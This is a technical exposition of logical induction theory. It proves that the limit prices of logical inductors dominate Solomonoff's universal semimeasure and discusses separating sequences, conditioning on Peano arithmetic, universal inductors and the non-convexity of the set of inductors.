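As in an earlier example, a trader that keeps buying a sentence as it gets cheaper stops the price of any unrefuted sentence from falling to zero. To compare prices across infinitely many sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues use a family of traders. They show that no efficient program can generate a sequence of traders in which trader k never risks more than $1 but gains at least $k in some plausible world.

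If there were such a family, one trader could combine its members by copying trader number j · 2^j at a scale of 2^(−j), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It would start the jth copy on day j · 2^j, so that only finitely many copies are active at once. Together the copies would risk at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The jth copy could gain $j, so the combined trader's possible gains would have no limit, and it would exploit the market.

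The first use of this lemma is to prove *uniform non-dogmatism*. Suppose a program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are jointly consistent with the theory. Then some ε > 0 exists such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, let φ_n say that the first n axioms of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, are all true. If the market treated each axiom as an independent coin toss, the price of φ_n would be 2^(−n), which falls to zero. The theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent.

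In the proof, trader k buys shares in these sentences at prices below 1/(k+1) dollars and stops when it has k + 1 shares, so it spends at most $1. If the limit prices had no positive lower bound, every trader in the family would eventually buy all its shares. All the sentences can be true together, so there is always a plausible world where the k + 1 shares are worth $1 each and the trader is at least $k ahead. This contradicts the lemma, so the limit prices must have a positive lower bound.

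The *Occam bounds* say how low the price of a single sentence can go. For some constant C > 0, every sentence φ that the theory does not refute has

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−K(φ)),

and every sentence that it does not prove has a limit price of at most 1 − C · 2^(−K(φ)). Here trader k sets aside 2^(−K(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, and buys up to k + 1 shares at prices below a (k+1)th of that amount. The amounts set aside add up to at most $1. The trader cannot calculate K(φ), but it can approximate 2^(−K(φ)) from below, and an estimate that is never too high never leads it to overspend.

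The Occam bounds are too weak to give dominance over M. The string of n 0s has complexity about K(n), so its Occam bound falls towards zero as n grows. M(x) does not fall to zero for these strings, because the program that prints 0s forever contributes the same positive amount to each.

### Why P_∞ dominates M

Trader k has a single dollar to spend across all strings. It can't set aside M(x) dollars for each string x, because the strings of each length contribute at least a fixed positive amount to the sum of M(x), which makes the total infinite. On day n, the trader compares the price of each of the first n strings with its current estimate of M(x). It buys when the price is below 1/(2(k+1)) times the estimate, with the usual ramp from nothing at that threshold to a whole share at half the threshold. It stops buying when it has spent the dollar.

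If Solomonoff's machine, fed with coin tosses, produces the sequence, then a share in x pays M(x) on average. The trader paid at most M(x)/(2(k+1)) for it, so each dollar spent buys an average payout of at least 2(k+1) dollars.

Suppose P_∞(x) is less than M(x)/(8(k+1)) for some string x. Once the estimate of M(x) passes half its true value, the price of x is low enough for a whole share on infinitely many days. If the trader ever spends 50 cents in total, its average payout is at least k + 1 dollars. If it never does, it always has enough money left for at least half a share of x, so it keeps buying and its average payout grows without limit.

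Either way, the average payout is at least k + 1 dollars, so at least one sequence pays that much. The theory does not constrain the bits, so this sequence occurs in a plausible world, where the trader is at least $k ahead. If P_∞ did not dominate M, such a string x would exist for every k, which the lemma rules out.

### Two sets that no program can separate

The dominance is strict, meaning that no constant multiple of M bounds P_∞ from above. The proof uses a set of sequences that has positive probability under P_∞ and zero probability under M.

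Suppose we number all programs and run each on input 0. We call a sequence of bits *separating* if its nth bit is 1 whenever program n outputs 1, and 0 whenever program n outputs 0. The other bits, for programs that output something else or never halt, can be anything. No program can compute a separating sequence, for much the same reason as in Putnam's argument. If one did, we could write another program that looks up its own bit in the sequence and outputs the opposite.

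P_∞ gives the separating sequences positive probability by uniform non-dogmatism. A single program can run all the programs side by side and list the sentence "b_n" when program n outputs 1 and "not b_n" when it outputs 0. These sentences are consistent with a theory that has no axioms about the bits. So there is an ε > 0 such that, for every m, the limit price of the conjunction of the first m sentences is at least ε. The separating sequences therefore have a total probability of at least ε.

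The total probability that M assigns to the strings of length k that begin some separating sequence can only fall as k grows. If this total approached a positive limit, say 0.0010, it would be below 0.0012 at some length k. A program with the finite list of those strings built in could then compute a separating sequence. For each later n, it would approximate M from below on the n-bit extensions of the listed strings until the estimates added up to 0.0009. It would then output the more probable value of the nth bit, which would have at least 0.00045 of this total. If that value were wrong, the n-bit strings that begin separating sequences would all have the other value, so their total probability would be less than 0.0012 − 0.00045 = 0.00075, but it is at least 0.0010.

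The program would then always be right, which is impossible, so M's total must fall to zero. P_∞'s total for the same strings never falls below ε, so for any constant, P_∞ exceeds M by more than that factor on some string. P_∞ is therefore not lower semicomputable, since M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

*Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019) calls a set of sequences *negligible* if M gives it probability zero in this sense, or equivalently if no program with random input has a positive chance of printing a member. A set can fail to be negligible even if every member is uncomputable. The set of all uncomputable sequences is an example, because fair coin tosses produce a member with probability 1.

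Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, give a more direct argument, which they trace to Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan. It reserves 2,048 programs that all follow the same plan. Each program follows the estimates of M until the strings that agree with all outputs so far have a total probability of at least 1/1,024. One program that has not yet halted then gives whichever of the two possible outputs has less of that probability. Each such step eliminates strings with a total probability of at least 1/2,048. Since the total probability under M is at most 1, this can happen at most 2,048 times, so there are enough programs. In the end, the strings that agree with the outputs have a total probability of at most 1/1,024. Reserving more programs gives a smaller limit, and the string length needed for each limit is computable. Bienvenu and Porter call a set with such a computable rate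 *deep*.

### Conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic

A *complete consistent extension* of Peano arithmetic adds axioms that settle every sentence without contradiction. Any such extension yields a separating sequence, whose nth bit is 1 if the extension contains the sentence "program n outputs 1 on input 0" and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic proves this sentence if the program outputs 1 and refutes it if the program outputs 0. So if a program with random input had a positive chance of printing a complete consistent extension, another program could convert its output and have the same chance of printing a separating sequence. M therefore gives the complete consistent extensions probability zero, a result that Bienvenu and Porter credit to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare.

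This is the obstacle to the earlier proposal to condition M on each sentence's bit as a proof search settles it. The same lookup works on any sequence with a 1 for every theorem and a 0 for every refuted sentence, even if the sequence is otherwise inconsistent. So the combined probability of the conditions falls to zero.

Suppose the sequences still allowed have probability 0.002 with φ true and 0.001 with φ false, so φ has conditional probability 2/3. The next condition might remove three quarters of the first group's probability, which lowers the conditional probability of φ to 1/3. The one after that might remove three quarters of the second group's probability, which brings it back to 2/3. These swings could continue forever, so the conditional probability might never converge. Each swing halves the total probability of the allowed sequences, so only finitely many could occur if that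 total had to stay above some ε > 0.

In a logical inductor, uniform non-dogmatism supplies that ε. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on an efficiently computable list of sentences, one more each day, gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, as long as the sentences are consistent with the original theory. A trader in the original market can copy bets from the conditional market. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 40 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 of a share of ψ, for a net cost of zero. If ψ is false, both shares are worth nothing. If ψ is true, the trader owes 40 cents and holds a share that pays a dollar if φ is true, as if it had bought φ for 40 cents.

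This trade divides by the price of ψ, and a trader's formula may do that only if the price stays bounded away from zero. One can therefore start with a logical inductor that has no axioms and condition it on Peano arithmetic, but conditioning M in this way would not be safe.

### The error limit that P_∞ inherits

If a computable measure μ generates the bits, the two dominance inequalities combine to give

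P_∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) ≥ C · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The proof of M's error limit used only an inequality of this form, so the same steps apply to P_∞, with s_t now standing for the squared error of P_∞'s forecasts:

E[s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + ln(1/C).

For a source of 20 bits, M's bound is 13.9. If C were 1/1,000, the bound for P_∞ would be 20.8. The extra term is the same for every source, like the constant for changing universal machines. On any string, P_∞'s logarithmic loss exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. On prefixes of separating sequences, however, M's loss can exceed P_∞'s by any number of bits.

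The theorem does not give a value for C, and no value works for all logical inductors. For LIA, a value follows from the limit on each trader's profit. A modified version of the lemma's combined trader copies trader number 4^j at a scale of 2^(−j). If P_∞(x) were below M(x)/(8(4^j + 1)) for some x, this trader could gain at least 2^j − 1 dollars. A budget of $1 is enough for it, so if it is number 20 in LIA's list, its profit stays below 3 · 2²¹, or about $6.3 million. With j = 23 the gain would be about $8.4 million, which is impossible, so C is at least about 2^(−49). This adds 34 to the error limit.

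For a combined trader at position m in the list, the same calculation adds (2m + 9) ln 2. Position 20 is unrealistic for this trader because its program has to include a way of approximating M. If the program and its time limit took 1,000 bits and the list ran from shortest to longest, the added term would be a number with about 300 digits. With the self-delimiting code described earlier, the term itself would be about 1,420.

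Even with a small constant, P_∞ would not be usable, because it is only limit-computable, as M's forecasts are. M(x) can at least be estimated without ever overshooting, while an estimate of P_∞(x) can be too high or too low.

The prices on a single day are not guaranteed to dominate M. LIA assigns price zero to every sentence that its traders have not yet mentioned, so nearly every string has price zero, while M gives every string a positive probability. Even a market without these zero prices could not dominate M on a given day, because each day's prices are computable.

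One could instead have the deductive process publish each bit as it arrives and use the price of the next bit as the forecast. This forecaster is computable, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which it fails at every step. The dominance theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to limit prices, while the forecaster must use the price at the time of the forecast.

### Universal inductors

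A *universal inductor* is a logical inductor built for bit sequences. Its sentences are combinations of statements such as "the fifth bit is 1", and its deductive process outputs nothing. On every day, not only in the limit, its prices form a computable probability distribution over infinite sequences.

*What are universal inductors again* explains how to construct one. The construction keeps LIA's traders and changes only the search for prices. On day n, let f be the position of the furthest bit that any trader's formula mentions. The market assigns a probability to each of the 2^f strings of length f and treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. LIA's rule adds demand to each price separately, which could produce prices that don't add up to 1. The new rule adds the traders' net demand to the whole list of probabilities, then replaces the result with the nearest probability distribution.

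By Brouwer's theorem, this rule leaves some list unchanged. If every probability in that list is positive, the traders' net demand is zero. If some are zero, the post proves that the net trade amounts to selling only strings priced at zero, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

Coherent daily prices are compatible with the earlier result that no computable function is both coherent and certain of every theorem of arithmetic. A universal inductor has no theorems of arithmetic to be certain of, and a program can always check whether a combination of finitely many bits is contradictory. To reason about arithmetic, one assigns a bit to each sentence and conditions each day on what a proof search has found. The same inductor can be conditioned on Peano arithmetic for one purpose and on ZFC for another.

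On a given day, a universal inductor still gives some strings far less probability than M does. If the traders have mentioned only the first 1,000 bits, the inductor gives a string of a million 0s a probability of at most 2^(−999,000). M gives it about one in a million if the program that prints 0s forever takes 20 bits.

### How much the limits can vary

Every logical inductor's limit dominates M, but this leaves a lot of freedom in the limit prices. Suppose we want the limit price of b₁ to be 0.9. We can add one more trader to LIA's firm, at full weight and with no budget limit, that buys 0.9 − p shares of b₁ when the price is p, and so sells when p is above 0.9. If b₁ had a 90% chance of being true, this trader would gain (0.9 − p)² on average each day.

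The firm gains less than $1 in any world, and its other members lose at most $2, so the new trader always gains less than $3. Its average gain over the two possible values of b₁ is therefore also below $3. This means the squared gaps between the price and 90 cents add up to less than 3, so the price converges to 90 cents. The trader's losses are also limited. Its average gain is never negative and it gains at most $3 when b₁ is true, so it loses at most $27 when b₁ is false. The other traders' profits therefore remain bounded, and the market is still a logical inductor.

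The target could also have been 10^(−100), so no single C works for every logical inductor. One can also set targets for any finite list of strings. For any probability distribution over sequences, some universal inductor has limit prices arbitrarily close to the distribution's probabilities for those strings.

Agreement on finitely many strings is a weak kind of closeness, however. A distribution can give probability 1 to a sequence that is not even limit-computable, but every universal inductor's limit gives that sequence probability 0. If the limit gave it positive probability, then after some finite prefix the sequence would have more than half of the remaining probability. One could then find each further bit by choosing the more probable value. Since the limit prices are limit-computable, the sequence would be too.

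An average of logical inductors may not be a logical inductor, whereas an average of universal mixtures is always a universal mixture. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, which answers a question from Sam Eisenstat, gives a counterexample with two markets. It uses sentences χ_n, each true exactly when its own price in the first market on day n is below 50 cents. The first market's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second market is built to resist slower traders, which have time to calculate the first market's prices, so its prices approach a dollar for true sentences and zero for false ones. The average of the two markets therefore prices true sentences at about 75 cents and false ones at about 25. A trader can exploit this average by buying at 75 and selling at 25, waiting for each sentence to be settled, and making about 25 cents every time.

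The counterexample does not rule out that the average of two *limits* is the limit of another logical inductor. Most weighted averages of two different limits are not the limit of any logical inductor, because there are uncountably many ways to weight them but only countably many programs, and each logical inductor is a program. The discussion of the counterexample left the case of equal weights open.

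The time limit on traders matters less for the limit than for daily prices. By the argument in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, reading a polynomial-time universal inductor only on widely spaced days gives a universal inductor that resists exponential-time traders, and skipping days does not change the limit. Any market that resists exponential-time traders also resists polynomial-time ones, so the two kinds of universal inductor have the same set of possible limits.

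Any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so changing the machine shifts the log-probability of every string by at most a constant number of bits. It is not clear that a similar constant exists for universal inductors. The proof that P_∞ dominates M relies on estimates of M that are never too high, so a trader never pays more for a string than its probability under M. A trader that tried to enforce another inductor's limit prices in the same way would have only estimates that can be too high, and might spend its dollar on strings to which that limit gives almost no probability.
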